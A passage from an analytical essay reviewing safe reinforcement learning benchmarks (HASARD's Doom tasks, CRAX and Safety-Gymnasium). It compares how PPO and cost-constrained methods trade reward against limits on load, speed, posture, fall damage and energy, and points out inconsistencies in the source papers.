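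PPOLag and PPOPID target the cost budget of 50 and mostly end up close to it, sometimes slightly above. Tomilin and colleagues describe PPOPID as consistently meeting the constraints, although its cost at Level 2 is 50.30, an excess that hardly matters in practice. PPOLag also stays close to the budget with the full set of Doom controls, which has 864 combinations of key presses and two continuous aiming movements. Its average cost was 52.74 with the full controls and 52.41 with the shorter list of actions. The larger choice of actions made the task harder to learn, and reward fell from 7.51 to 4.97.

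Tomilin and colleagues also trained a reward-only agent with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the older algorithm that PPO simplifies, and it overloaded too. At Level 1, its cost of 144.79 was higher than PPO's and its reward of 7.24 was lower. An agent trained only on reward can evidently learn to carry more than the load that would earn it the most reward.

The same pattern appears within the main table at Level 2. The fixed-penalty learner earns 79% more reward than PPO with about a sixteenth of the cost, and PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O also earn more than PPO. At Level 3, four of the five methods that use the cost signal again earn more than PPO, although the smallest gap, 2.03 against 1.99, can't be interpreted without a measure of the variation between seeds.

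These numbers contradict Tomilin and colleagues' claim, in their discussion of the main results, that PPO ends up "setting upper bounds on reward and cost in all environments". Their appendix makes the narrower claim that it does so in most Level 2 tasks. Even at Level 1, the claim holds only among the trained agents. A human player averaged a reward of 18.60 and a cost of 42.83 over ten episodes, almost twice PPO's reward and well under half its cost. The human earned 16.85 at Level 2 and 9.00 at Level 3, with costs of about 31 at both. The HASARD project page states both that PPO sets an upper bound on reward at Level 1 and that the expert human surpasses all the other methods.

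The human comparison is not quite fair, since the player had the full set of Doom controls, including a key for moving faster. Tomilin and colleagues disabled that key when they tested PPOLag with the same controls, but they do not mention disabling it for the human. Speed is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though, because they also report that the human won at the higher levels through strategies that none of the agents learned, such as discarding very heavy weapons far from home. The agents left heavy weapons alone instead, and at Level 3 none of them learned to avoid the decoys.

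### Why the reward-only learner earned less

An agent that ignores cost can still behave the same way as one that takes it into account, so a perfect reward-maximiser would adopt the cautious behaviour if it earned more. PPO's lower reward at Levels 2 and 3 therefore means that its training did not reach the policy that earns the most reward, for reasons that remain unclear.

Poor exploration is one likely reason. An agent that has trouble finding its way may settle on a mediocre routine, such as picking up whatever it meets and walking slowly back. At Level 2 the agent can no longer see most of the weapons or the delivery zone from where it starts, and PPO's reward falls by more than half. The images are also part of the difficulty. When Tomilin and colleagues replaced the camera image with one that showed each kind of object in its own plain colour, PPOPID's reward at Level 2 rose by 21%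 at a similar cost. In *CRAX*, their later suite, they likewise conclude that learning safe policies from images remains largely unsolved.

The results of the fixed-penalty learner also support this conclusion. The learner earned more at Level 2 than at the easier Level 1, and almost nothing at Level 3, which would not happen if the method reliably found the best policy.

Delayed reward could also make overloading hard to unlearn. The agent picks up a weapon, slows down and receives its reward only at the delivery zone, perhaps hundreds of steps later. To learn that the last weapon was a mistake, it has to connect that pickup with a slower trip and fewer deliveries in the rest of the episode. The cost signal provides much earlier feedback because it rises to ten times its normal rate at the step when the agent picks up too much. The penalty may therefore have helped the fixed-penalty learner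 at Level 2 by teaching it to avoid overloading, which would have increased its reward even without the penalty.

The training algorithm discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per decision, but this should discourage overloading. If the walk home takes 50 decisions at normal speed, the reward at the end counts for about 61% of its value when the agent sets off. At half speed, the walk takes 100 decisions and the reward counts for about 37%. An agent that responded correctly to this discount would carry less than one that valued all rewards equally. If delay explains PPO's behaviour, it does so by making the effects of weight hard to learn.

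The early warning from a penalty can make an agent too cautious. An agent that is still exploring Level 3 runs into acid pits and into decoys that raise its cost without earning any reward. A fixed-penalty learner can avoid all of this by not collecting, and its scores suggest that it did. PPOPID also became cautious at Level 3. Maps of its movements after 100 million steps show it covering most of the area at Level 1 but staying mainly around the starting zone at Level 3.

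The limit may also not be binding. PPO exceeded the capacity at every level, but that shows only what this learner did. The idealised carrier gives a rough idea of how much overloading reward could justify. Its best load was 27% over capacity, and it carried that load 58% of the time, which comes to a cost of about 32 per episode under HASARD's formula. The capacity would be binding for such a carrier, but a budget of 50 would not. PPO's cost was more than three times the carrier's. The Doom agent collects weapons one by one over a larger area, so its best load could differ considerably, but the comparison makes it doubtful that maximising reward required so much weight.

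At Level 3, PPOLag and PPOPID ended with average costs of 32 and 34, which were below budget, so their Lagrange multipliers should have fallen towards zero. If they did, both agents were in effect training on reward alone, yet their costs did not rise to PPO's 118 and they earned at least as much reward as PPO. Where an agent ended up would then have depended on the path its training took. This inference is uncertain, because an average of 34 could combine seeds close to 50 with seeds that hardly moved, and because the cost at this level includes falls into acid as well as excess weight.

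Incomplete learning is the best supported of the three explanations, and the delay in the reward probably contributes to it. It is still unclear whether the limit is binding, because nobody has shown what the best policy would be without it. The human player stayed within the budget on average at every level, so the human scores do not show what that player could earn by ignoring it. A simple test would be to continue training, on reward alone, an agent that already earns well with loads below capacity. The limit would be binding for policies close to the agent's own if it began to overload and earned more, but not if it kept its loads down.

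### When overloading drops everything

HASARD also has a version with a budget of zero and stricter environment rules. Each time the agent exceeds its capacity, it loses all the weapons it has collected, has to start again, and incurs a cost of 10. Tomilin and colleagues tested three methods on Level 1 of this version with five seeds each, and their training curves run to 300 million steps instead of 500 million.

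PPO earned 13.97 at an average cost of 0.70. Each overload adds 10 to the cost, so PPO overloaded seven times per hundred episodes, and at least 93% of its episodes contained no overload. PPO had no access to the cost, but it learned to leave the heavier weapons on the ground because picking them up made it lose everything it had gathered. This physical consequence was enough to keep an agent trained only on reward within its capacity almost all the time, whereas the milder consequence of walking slowly was not.

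Tomilin and colleagues describe PPO's reward in the strict version as similar to its reward in the ordinary one, but it is 44% higher (13.97 against 9.68). Below capacity, the two versions work the same way, so an agent that almost never overloads in the strict version could follow the same policy in the ordinary version and earn about the same reward. If the scores are comparable, PPO, which learns only from reward, was overloading in the ordinary version and earning less than it could have by staying within capacity. The harsh consequence in the strict version seems to have discouraged overloading more effectively than the slowdown in the ordinary one.

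The methods that used the cost signal earned less reward. PPOLag earned 0.01 at a cost of 0.00, so it delivered almost nothing. With a budget of zero, its multiplier could only rise, which is the problem described earlier for hard limits. The fixed-penalty learner earned 5.19 at a cost of 0.03, or about three overloads in a thousand episodes. Tomilin and colleagues report that both methods became so cautious that they kept choosing to do nothing. That is true of most HASARD tasks but doesn't fit the fixed-penalty learner here, which collected over a third of PPO's reward and overloaded far less often.

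PPOLag ranks first in this version on cost alone. It met the strictest requirement, never exceeding the limit, by leaving the job undone. Tomilin and colleagues suggest training such agents with a budget that starts high and gradually shrinks to zero, so that they learn to deliver before they have to avoid every violation, but they leave the idea for future work.

### The size of the penalty

Tomilin and colleagues tested how much the size of the penalty matters by training the fixed-penalty learner on Level 1 of the ordinary version with four penalty multipliers.

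| Penalty per unit of cost | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16.40 | 9.09 |
| 0.5 | 3.86 | 1.64 |
| 1.0 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 2.0 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

These results can be compared only with each other. The main experiments also used a multiple of 1.0 on Level 1, but there the same method had a reward of 5.47 and a cost of 3.67, compared with 0.13 and 0.10 in the table above. Tomilin and colleagues do not explain the difference. Because of this mismatch, comparing the 16.40 with PPO's 9.68 cannot show that a light penalty raises reward by two-thirds. The mismatch also weakens the comparison between PPO's scores in the strict and ordinary versions, since those come from separate sets of runs too.

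In the sweep, raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.5 removes about three-quarters of the reward, and at 2.0 the agent delivers nothing. An agent that always carried loads just under capacity would incur no penalty at any of these settings, so it could still earn reward. The heavier penalties seem to prevent the agent from learning to collect at all. The idealised carrier stayed at capacity however high the penalty went, because it already knew the best load for every setting. A real learner begins by picking things up at random, and a severe penalty reduces the reward from its first attempts so much that it stops collecting before it has found out what a light load can earn.

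Even with the lightest penalty, the cost was only 9.09, far below the apparent budget of 50. A designer who wanted the agent to use the full budget would need a penalty multiple below 0.1.

### Contradictions in the task's description

The paper by Tomilin and colleagues gives more than one version of several rules, and some of the differences affect what the results mean. The most serious difference is between two lists of weapon weights, one given with the task description and the other with the cost formula.

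| Weapon | Reward | Weight in the task description | Weight in the cost section | Reward per unit of weight, using the cost section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pistol | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.00 |
| Shotgun | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.67 |
| Super shotgun | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.33 |
| Chaingun | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Rocket launcher | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Plasma rifle | 0.85 | 0.85 | 3.00 | 0.28 |
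| BFG 9000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.17 |

With the weights in the task description, every weapon gives the same reward per unit of weight, and the agent must decide how much to carry. With the other weights, a pistol gives twelve times as much reward per unit of weight as a BFG 9000. Leaving the heaviest guns behind would then be worthwhile even for an agent trained without a carrying limit, so the agents' avoidance of heavy weapons would be much weaker evidence that they had adapted to their capacity.

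Tomilin and colleagues define the carrying capacity as c but never give its value, so readers can't tell whether a single BFG 9000 exceeds it. Their account of the strict version suggests that it might. They say PPO ignored heavy weapons because these brought no reward, which makes most sense if the heaviest ones exceed the capacity on their own, or nearly do. Without the value, it is also hard to tell how the reward-only learner in the ordinary version was about 50% overloaded on average while supposedly avoiding heavy weapons. It may have collected many light ones.

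The minimum speed also has two values, 10% of normal speed in the formula and 25% in the next sentence. This difference could determine whether carrying a very large load is worthwhile. Suppose the capacity were 1 and the weapons had the weights in the task description, so that ten of them together weighed 5.5 on average. The idealised carrier would earn about twice as much from taking all ten as from its 27% overload if the minimum speed were 25%, but slightly less if it were 10%.

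Tomilin and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of when the agent earns its reward. They write in the task description that the agent is rewarded on delivery, and elsewhere they single out Armament Burden for its long-delayed rewards. But their reward formula adds up the weapons picked up at each step. Delivery is the more likely reading, since the whole task is built around it. If the formula were right, delayed rewards could not explain the reward-only learner's poor results, and the agent would need to go home only to recover its speed and make new weapons appear.

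The cost formula counts the weight of weapons but has no term for decoys or falls into acid, both of which are supposed to raise the cost at Level 3. Tomilin and colleagues report only the total cost, so PPO's 118.22 at that level may include an unknown amount from falls into acid.

Reading the code that ran the experiments would settle most of these points. Tomilin and colleagues have released it as a Python package. The description that accompanies version 0.2.0 covers the design and installation but does not give the weights, the capacity or the minimum speed. Anyone who repeats the experiment should take those values from the source code and publish them with the results.

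The broad findings hold despite the contradictions, because they are measurements of what the program did, whatever its exact rules were. In the ordinary version, the reward-only learner's cost was about twice the apparent budget at every level, and in the strict version the learner hardly overloaded at all. The explanations for these results are less certain, because they depend on how much each weapon weighed and when it gave a reward.

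### Loads that the agent does not choose

Many robot simulators include a payload without testing whether the robot limits it. In LocoMuJoCo's simulation of the humanoid robot *Atlas*, for example, the Carry task requires the robot to walk forward at 1.25 metres per second while holding a weight. The experimenter can set the weight's mass and hide it from the robot's observations. This tests whether a policy can cope with a load, but the robot never decides how much to carry.

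A test of restraint needs an agent that can choose its load and a reward that grows with that load. Armament Burden has both, so it is useful despite its crude physics. Tomilin and colleagues propose a harder variant that also limits how often the agent may visit the delivery zone. With fewer visits, each trip would have to bring back more, which would increase the pressure to overload. The agent could no longer stay within the carrying limit simply by making many light trips.

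## Experiments on speed, falling and posture

In a speed-limit test, a simulated body earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost at every step on which it exceeds a set speed. The only physical consequence of speeding in these simulators is a greater chance of falling over. The overloaded agent in Armament Burden slows down, whereas a speeding robot covers more ground and earns more reward. An agent trained on reward alone should therefore break the limit, and the interesting result is how much reward other agents give up to keep to it.

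### The speed limit in Safety-Gymnasium

Ji and colleagues built the test on six standard bodies from the physics simulator MuJoCo: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a two-dimensional "half-cheetah", a four-legged ant, a swimmer and a humanoid. The agent controls the torques at the joints, and each step above the speed limit adds 1 to the cost. With a budget of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, a robot may exceed the limit 2.5% of the time.

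According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* documentation, the designers trained PPO with each body for a million steps and set the speed limit at half the highest speed it reached. The limit is 1.41 metres per second for the humanoid and 2.62 for the ant. An earlier version of the tasks set the humanoid's limit at 2.35, and the swimmer's limit has since gone up almost fivefold. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), which still uses these tasks, justifies speed limits as a way to prevent mechanical instability, but the halving rule doesn't take into account when a body becomes unstable.

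Halving does make the limit almost certain to bind. PPO's cost was about 960 with both the ant and the humanoid, so it exceeded the limit on about 96% of steps. PPOLag reduced the cost by 98% and the reward by 45% on average over the six bodies. A robot running at half speed would lose roughly that much reward if reward were proportional to speed. The humanoid lost only 28%. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023) points out that a high score in these tasks doesn't depend on speed alone, and the humanoid also earns a bonus for every step it stays upright.

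The results reported by Ji and colleagues include a few exceptions to their statement that all the safe methods kept their average cost within the limit on the speed tasks. With the swimmer, PPOLag exceeded the limit by 11% and FOCOPS by 30%. A multiplier method built on the older algorithm TRPO had more than twice the permitted cost with the humanoid.

An algorithm that earns more reward can also break a fixed limit more often. Ji and colleagues ran versions of the test in which several agents share one body, each controlling some of its joints. With the humanoid, the HAPPO algorithm earned 2.8 times as much reward as the MAPPO algorithm, but its average cost was about 430, compared with about 160 for MAPPO. Neither algorithm took the cost into account.

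### Why PPO exceeds a limit of "1.0"

The CRAX suite adopted the speed test and gave it three levels, with limits at 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5 times a baseline. Tomilin and colleagues describe the baseline as the speed an unconstrained agent with the same body reaches. By that description, PPO should hardly exceed the Level 1 limit, but with the humanoid it accumulated a cost of 1,153 against a budget of 25.

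The limits explain this. Safety-Gymnasium set its limits at half the speed that PPO reached. CRAX's Level 1 limits match these after rounding for all five bodies with published limits in both suites, so CRAX's three levels are a half, three-eighths and a quarter of that speed. PPO had trained for only a million steps when it reached that speed, while CRAX trains its agents for 500 million, so PPO agents trained in CRAX can probably move a good deal faster.

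The two versions of the test otherwise give similar results. Tomilin and colleagues trained a multiplier method on the ant in both suites for two million steps, with the same limit and budget. In both, reward settled near 3,000 and the cost hovered around 25.

### The humanoid at three speed limits

CRAX's main speed experiment uses the humanoid. An episode lasts up to 2,000 steps of 0.015 seconds each, or 30 seconds. If each step over the speed limit adds 1 to the cost, as in Safety-Gymnasium, the budget of 25 allows less than 0.4 seconds of speeding per episode.

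| Method | Reward at 1.41 m/s | Cost | Reward at 1.06 m/s | Cost | Reward at 0.71 m/s | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5,376 | 1,153.0 | 5,966 | 1,244.7 | 2,583 | 606.5 |
| Fixed penalty | 2,220 | 1.0 | 1,542 | 0.4 | 887 | 1.5 |
| PPOLag | 2,443 | 12.0 | 1,594 | 13.9 | 844 | 14.5 |
| PPOPID | 2,416 | 14.3 | 1,259 | 9.0 | 902 | 4.2 |
| PPOSauté | 2,866 | 480.5 | 1,372 | 267.3 | 972 | 220.5 |
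| P3O | 1,626 | 19.3 | 1,786 | 18.1 | 856 | 19.7 |
| FOCOPS | 228 | 3.1 | 120 | 3.3 | 79 | 4.5 |
| CRPO | 2,824 | 29.0 | 2,953 | 30.0 | 2,846 | 36.3 |

At Level 1, PPOLag has the highest reward of the methods that stay within budget, though it is 55% lower than PPO's. The fixed-penalty learner's reward is 59% lower than PPO's, and it almost never speeds. CRPO gets more reward than PPOLag or the fixed-penalty learner, but it counts as unsafe because it exceeds the speed limit for four more steps (0.06 seconds) than the budget allows.

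The reward lost by staying within budget is harder to measure at Level 3. PPOPID, the best method within budget there, gets 65% less reward than PPO at the same level. But PPO ignores the cost, and the levels differ mainly in their speed limit, so PPO should get about the same reward at all three. Instead, its reward at Level 3 is less than half its reward at Level 1, and its cost is lower even though the speed limit is stricter. Some of the ten Level 3 seeds probably never learned to run well. PPOPID's Level 3 reward is 83% lower than PPO's Level 1 reward.

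Most of that loss doesn't seem to come from the speed limit. At Level 3, CRPO earned about 2,850 while speeding for an average of 36 steps out of 2,000, which is 11 more than the budget allows. PPO averaged less than 3 points per step at Level 1, so 11 extra steps cannot explain CRPO's lead of more than 1,900 over PPOPID. A slow walk can evidently earn around 2,800 in this task. CRPO's reward also hardly changed between levels, even though its limit halved. The other methods seem to have lost most of their reward by walking badly, and the strictest limit itself probably causes a loss closer to CRPO's 47% than to PPOPID's 83%.

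In Safety-Gymnasium, with the same humanoid limit, FOCOPS kept 71% of PPO's reward and stayed within budget, but in CRAX it kept only 4%. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* calls the speed tasks relatively easy because they have no obstacles or random elements, and reports that every algorithm it tested learned them well. How well an algorithm learns them evidently depends on the implementation.

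### Limits on posture

Safety-Gymnasium also has a posture limit, for a pair of robot hands that throw and catch a ball. One joint in the forefinger can bend 20 degrees either way, and the agent incurs a cost of 1 at each step on which it bends the joint more than 10 degrees. A stricter version sets such limits on three of the finger's joints. The hand can physically exceed the limit, and nothing breaks if it does.

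CRAX extends the idea to whole bodies. In Humanoid Height, the robot must move forward while keeping its centre of mass below 1.30, 1.15 or 1.00 metres, depending on the level. The cost grows with the height above the limit, so walking upright incurs much more of it than rising slightly over the limit.

| Method | Level 1 reward | Level 1 cost | Level 2 reward | Level 2 cost | Level 3 reward | Level 3 cost |
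|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5,230 | 20.2 | 3,532 | 52.1 | 3,868 | 53.8 |
| Fixed penalty | 3,874 | 15.0 | 3,657 | 33.8 | 3,754 | 57.5 |
| PPOLag | 2,793 | 6.4 | 1,703 | 5.5 | 1,984 | 6.2 |
| PPOPID | 3,717 | 7.6 | 1,087 | 5.4 | 2,658 | 6.0 |
| P3O | 2,329 | 6.9 | 2,311 | 4.5 | 2,753 | 5.4 |

At Level 1, PPO stays within budget, so the limit isn't binding for it, yet PPOLag's reward was 47% lower. The limit can't explain this gap, because PPOLag's multiplier starts at zero and its measured cost never exceeded the budget during training, so it should have learned much as PPO does. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a different base algorithm that reuses stored experience, exceeded the budget when trained on reward alone. When Tomilin and colleagues added a multiplier to SAC, it stayed within budget with a reward of 4,988. Whether the limit is binding therefore depends on the learning algorithm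 as well as the task.

PPO and the fixed-penalty learner both exceed the budget at Levels 2 and 3, and at Level 3 the fixed-penalty learner's cost is even higher than PPO's. That learner's penalty multiple is 1.0, so a cost of 57 takes only 57 points off a reward of nearly 3,800.

The rewards overstate how well the methods within budget perform. The agent gets 1 point per step whatever it does, plus its forward speed and minus a small deduction for effort. A robot that lay still for a full episode of 1,000 steps would score about 1,000, so PPOPID's 1,087 at Level 2 reflects hardly any forward movement. If 1,000 points are subtracted from both scores, PPOLag's reward at Level 2 is 72% lower than PPO's, instead of 52% lower.

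In Spider Lift, a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping two, three or four of its feet off the ground, and each contact between a restricted foot and the floor adds to the cost. At Level 1, limiting these contacts reduced the reward only slightly. P3O earned a reward of 16.6 at a cost of 12.1, while PPO earned 16.8 at a cost of 59.5. At Level 2, P3O still earned 13.6 within the cost limit, while PPOLag's reward fell to 4.9.

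At Level 3, only the two middle legs may touch the ground. PPO had a reward of 15.6 and a cost of 136. PPOLag and PPOPID had rewards of 0.0 and costs of 1.4 and 1.6, and P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO had rewards of no more than 0.1. No method produced a compliant walk, so it isn't clear that this body can walk on its two middle legs. The fixed-penalty learner had a reward of 17.5 and a cost of 116. If its penalty was on the same scale as the published scores, its total was about −98, whereas not walking would have given it roughly zero. Either training failed to find that better option or it used a different scale.

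### Falling in Precipice Plunge

Precipice Plunge, another of HASARD's Doom tasks, starts the agent at the top of a cave and rewards it with 0.05 for every unit of depth it gains. A drop of up to 96 units does no harm, and each further unit removes 0.1 health points. Lost health counts against a budget that appears to be 50, as in Armament Burden. At Level 1 a winding staircase leads down in steps of 24 units, so an agent can reach the bottom unhurt.

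| Method | Level 1 reward | Level 1 cost | Level 2 reward | Level 2 cost | Level 3 reward | Level 3 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 243.42 | 475.62 | 324.69 | 608.07 | 487.17 | 894.22 |
| Fixed penalty | 237.72 | 0.69 | 162.01 | 61.19 | 15.39 | 6.64 |
| PPOLag | 147.24 | 44.96 | 105.01 | 52.39 | 23.87 | 34.98 |
| PPOPID | 231.53 | 43.91 | 162.16 | 50.77 | 54.02 | 49.57 |
| P3O | 242.53 | 176.41 | 247.05 | 178.56 | 269.14 | 428.72 |

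PPO's scores at Level 1 indicate that it jumped almost every time. Its reward of 243.42 corresponds to a descent of about 4,868 units. A single fall of that length does (4,868 − 96) × 0.1 = 477 points of damage, and PPO's average cost was 476. Maps of the agents' positions, which Tomilin and colleagues drew after 100 million steps of training, also show PPO going straight down and PPOPID following the winding path.

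The fixed-penalty learner got 98% of PPO's reward with almost no damage. The reward depends on depth, and the stairs go as deep as the jump, so an agent that avoids damage loses almost no reward as long as it gets down within its 60 seconds. PPO jumps because training discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per decision, which makes a descent spread evenly over 100 decisions worth only about 63% of the same depth gained at once. Limiting fall damage therefore lowers the discounted reward that the algorithm maximises, but hardly changes the total reported in the results.

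A fixed penalty works here once it is large enough, and the formulas show how large that is. Each extra unit of a long fall earns 0.05 and does 0.1 of damage, so a penalty multiple above 0.5 makes every extra unit a net loss. When Tomilin and colleagues varied the multiple, the cost was 408 at 0.1 and 399 at 0.5, then dropped to 2.3 at 1.0 and 1.2 at 2.0. (These runs can't be compared with the main ones, because the reward reached 610, far more than the Level 1 cave seems to allow.)

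The harder levels replace the staircase with pillars of random height and larger drops between them, and at Level 3 the pillars also move up and down. PPOPID earned half of PPO's reward at Level 2, with a cost just over 50, and 11% of PPO's reward at Level 3. Costs in HASARD are avoidable by design, so a skilled agent could presumably do much better. Judging distance is part of the difficulty, since the agents' reward at Level 2 rose by 34% when Tomilin and colleagues added depth information to the camera image.

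Precipice Plunge also has a version with a budget of zero, in which any fall damage ends the episode. PPO earned a reward of 38.4 and the fixed-penalty learner 37.0, both at a cost of exactly 10. PPOLag earned 194.4 at a cost of 0.65. If each violation adds 10 to the cost, as in the strict version of Armament Burden, the first two agents had a harmful fall in every episode and PPOLag had one in about 6.5% of episodes. Tomilin and colleagues slightly overstate PPOLag's result when they write that it reached the bottom "without falling a single time".

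Ending the episode didn't teach PPO to take the stairs, although losing its load had taught it to stay within its carrying capacity. The likely reason is that an overloaded agent in the strict Armament Burden loses its weapons before it is rewarded for them, whereas an agent that jumps into the cave collects reward on the way down. The fixed-penalty learner still came out about 27 points ahead after its penalty of 10. A jump worth 38 points stops being worthwhile only when that penalty is multiplied by more than 3.8. PPOLag's multiplier can get that high because it never decreases when the budget is zero. This left PPOLag almost idle in HASARD's other strict tasks, but here it seems to have led the agent to take the stairs.

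### Compliance by inactivity

In the strict versions of HASARD's other five tasks, PPOLag's reward was between 0.01 and 1.15. Its cost was low because it did very little of each task. The same was true of the agent in Spider Lift at Level 3 and of the fixed-penalty learner in the hardest cave, which got 3% as deep as PPO.

As with the heavier penalties in Armament Burden, these agents seem to have learned to stop trying because their early attempts were penalized. An agent that has stopped trying no longer gathers the experience that could teach it a safe way to do the task, so it tends not to start again.

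A humanoid that lies still under the low ceiling collects its point per step and looks moderately successful. A spider that stands still on all six feet, however, would break the rule in Spider Lift at every step. To get its cost down to 1.4, it must either hold the restricted feet in the air or end the episode early, which happens as soon as its torso sinks below 0.2 metres. Readers can't tell from reward and cost whether the spider balances without moving or collapses straight away. They could if the average episode length and the score of an agent that does nothing were also published.

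A positive budget makes this less likely, because it leaves the agent room to make mistakes while it learns. Wagner and colleagues object that the budget is supposed to state how much violation is acceptable, but in practice researchers also adjust it to make training work.

### Results across CRAX

CRAX has eight tasks at three levels, which makes 24 combinations. A method wins a combination if it has the highest reward among the methods that stay within budget.

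| Method | Combinations within budget | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 96% | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 6 |
| PPOPID | 79% | 1 |
| P3O | 71% | 8 |
| CRPO | 58% | 3 |
| Fixed penalty | 50% | 1 |
| PPOSauté | 25% | 1 |
| PPO | 12% | 2 |

PPOLag was the most reliable method but won no more often than PPO, which ignores the limits. PPO won at Level 1 of Humanoid Height and at Level 2 of a task about stepping between hazards, where it happened to stay within budget.

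P3O won most often but stayed within budget only 71% of the time. Its seven failures had costs between 25.2 and 29.0, all in tasks about steering around hazards or staying inside a boundary. In the three tasks that limit the robot's own speed, height or footing, P3O stayed within budget at every level and won six times out of nine. One of those six wins, Spider Lift at Level 3, had a reward of 0.1.

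Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPOLag with budgets of 15 and 35 instead of 25. It adapted to each, and tightening the budget by 10 lowered reward much more than loosening it by 10 raised it. Theory predicts a difference in this direction. An agent could meet a budget of 25 on average by using its best policy for 15 in half its episodes and its best policy for 35 in the other half. The best possible reward at 25 is therefore at least halfway between the best rewards at 15 and 35, so tightening the budget lowers the best possible reward at least as much as loosening it raises it.

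Two other experiments tried to help agents with the hardest levels. In the first, agents trained on Levels 1, 2 and 3 in turn, for the same total number of steps as agents that trained only on Level 3. This curriculum improved performance in Humanoid Height and the hazard-stepping task. It also helped every method except PPOPID in a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, but it did not improve performance in a task where agents drive to goals past hazards. HASARD had a similar result in a task where agents collect health items. A curriculum nearly tripled PPOPID's reward at Level 3, and the cost stayed within budget.

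In the second experiment, PPO trained a policy on Level 3 for half the steps, and a safe method continued training it for the other half. Of the four tasks tested, only hazard-stepping benefited. Agents trained directly on that task had become too cautious and left much of their budget unused, while an agent that could already walk used the budget better. With the robot arm, every method except FOCOPS was over budget after the transfer. Learning the task before the limit avoids inactivity, but it can leave habits that the later training doesn't remove.

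### What these simulators leave out

A simulated humanoid can exceed its speed limit throughout training and still start each episode undamaged, because its joints don't wear and its motors don't heat up. The cost signal stands in for this wear and heat, and the designer sets its size. A limit set at half the speed PPO reached after a million steps can test whether an agent stays within a given limit, but it provides no evidence about how fast a particular machine could safely go.

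The agents in CRAX's speed and posture tasks also have unusually good information about their own bodies, because they receive joint positions and velocities directly from the simulator. When Tomilin and colleagues gave agents camera images instead, no method, including PPO, learned anything useful in these tasks. A physical robot has to estimate its speed and height from imperfect sensors, so it may break a limit because it misjudged them.

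Simulated contact with the ground is another weak point, because running, crouching and lifting feet all depend on it. CRAX uses the GPU version of MuJoCo, which resolves contacts differently from the original and doesn't yet support some types of collision. Doom's physics is cruder still and doesn't simulate legs breaking in a fall. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that results from their suite may not carry over to complex real-world uses, and they name transfer to physical robots as the next step.

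## Experiments on energy and other supplies that run out

A speeding robot can get back under its limit by slowing down, and an overloaded one by dropping something. A robot with a nearly empty battery has no such remedy, because the charge it used an hour ago is gone. Energy, food and water are supplies. Whatever the agent uses at one step is missing at every later step until it refills, so the harm from overuse often arrives long after the action that made it unavoidable. (The remaining cost budget that Sauté RL adds to the agent's observations behaves like a supply too, except that nothing refills it within an episode.)

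### A robot that cannot get home

Most simulated energy stores follow some version of this rule:

$$E_{t+1}=\min\big(E_{\max},\ E_t-k(a_t)+g_t\big)$$

Here E_t is the energy stored at step t, k(a_t) is the energy that action a_t uses, g_t is the energy gained from food or a charger, and E_max is the most energy that can be stored.

Suppose a robot starts at a charger at one end of a corridor with a full battery of 20 units. Each metre takes one step and one unit of charge. A parcel worth 1 point lies at every third metre, and new parcels replace the old ones each time the robot recharges. A greedy robot always heads for the nearest parcel.

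| Parcels collected | Metres from the charger | Charge left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 17 |
| 2 | 6 | 14 |
| 3 | 9 | 11 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 |
| 6 | 18 | 2 |

The robot stops permanently at 20 metres. Its mistake was going past the 10-metre mark, when the battery was still half full and the reward did not indicate a problem.

A careful robot turns back after the third parcel and reaches the charger with 2 units left. If the charger supplies 10 units per step, the charge rises to 12 and then to the cap of 20, wasting 2 units. The robot collects three parcels in each 20-step cycle, so over 100 steps it collects 15, while the greedy robot collects 6.

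Over 20 steps, however, the greedy robot collects six parcels and the careful one three, so a test with short episodes would reward running the battery flat. Discounting has a similar effect even if the task never ends. With a discount factor of γ per step, the careful policy is worth more only if γ¹¹ + γ²⁰ is greater than 1, which requires γ above about 0.955. At 0.99, the careful policy is worth nearly three times as much as the greedy one. At 0.9, the greedy policy is worth more, so even an agent that learned perfectly would run its battery flat.

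### Survival, penalties and set points

The simplest design makes survival depend on energy. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for predator-prey ecosystem* (Palak, 2026) gives sheep and wolves in a simulated pasture capped stores of energy and water. An animal loses one unit of energy per step and dies when either store reaches zero. One version of the reward gives a point for every step the animal stays alive, so an agent that neglects its energy soon stops earning points, even though the reward has no energy term.

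Another design subtracts the energy used from the reward. This encourages the robot to save energy, but in the corridor that conflicts with keeping enough charge to get home. Suppose the penalty is β points per metre, with no discounting. A round trip to the third parcel covers 18 metres for 3 points, and every other round trip has the same ratio, so all of them lose reward once β exceeds 1/6. A one-way trip covers half the distance for the same parcels, so it still gains reward until β reaches 1/3. When β is between 1/6 and 1/3, the best policy is to walk to the sixth parcel and stay there with an almost empty battery. Above 1/3, the robot never leaves the charger. No β above 1/6 makes the robot both collect parcels and recharge, because the walk home uses energy and earns nothing.

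Homeostatic reinforcement learning borrows a third design from physiology. The agent has a set point for its energy, and both too little and too much count against it. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, describe it as a link between reinforcement learning and drive reduction, the psychological theory that animals act to relieve needs. They extended it to stores that change continuously. In the step-by-step version, let D_t be the squared distance between the agent's energy and its set point. The reward is the amount by which that distance shrinks:

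$$r_t=D_t-D_{t+1}$$

*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) uses this kind of squared distance. Its agent loses 0.003 units of energy per step and gains 0.1 from a meal, so one meal covers about 33 steps. If the set point is 0 and we ignore the small loss during the meal, an agent at −0.10 that eats reaches 0 and earns 0.01. An agent already at 0 ends up at 0.10 and loses 0.01. A meal at −0.05 earns 0, because it leaves the agent as far above the set point as it was below. The episode ends if energy gets too high or too low.

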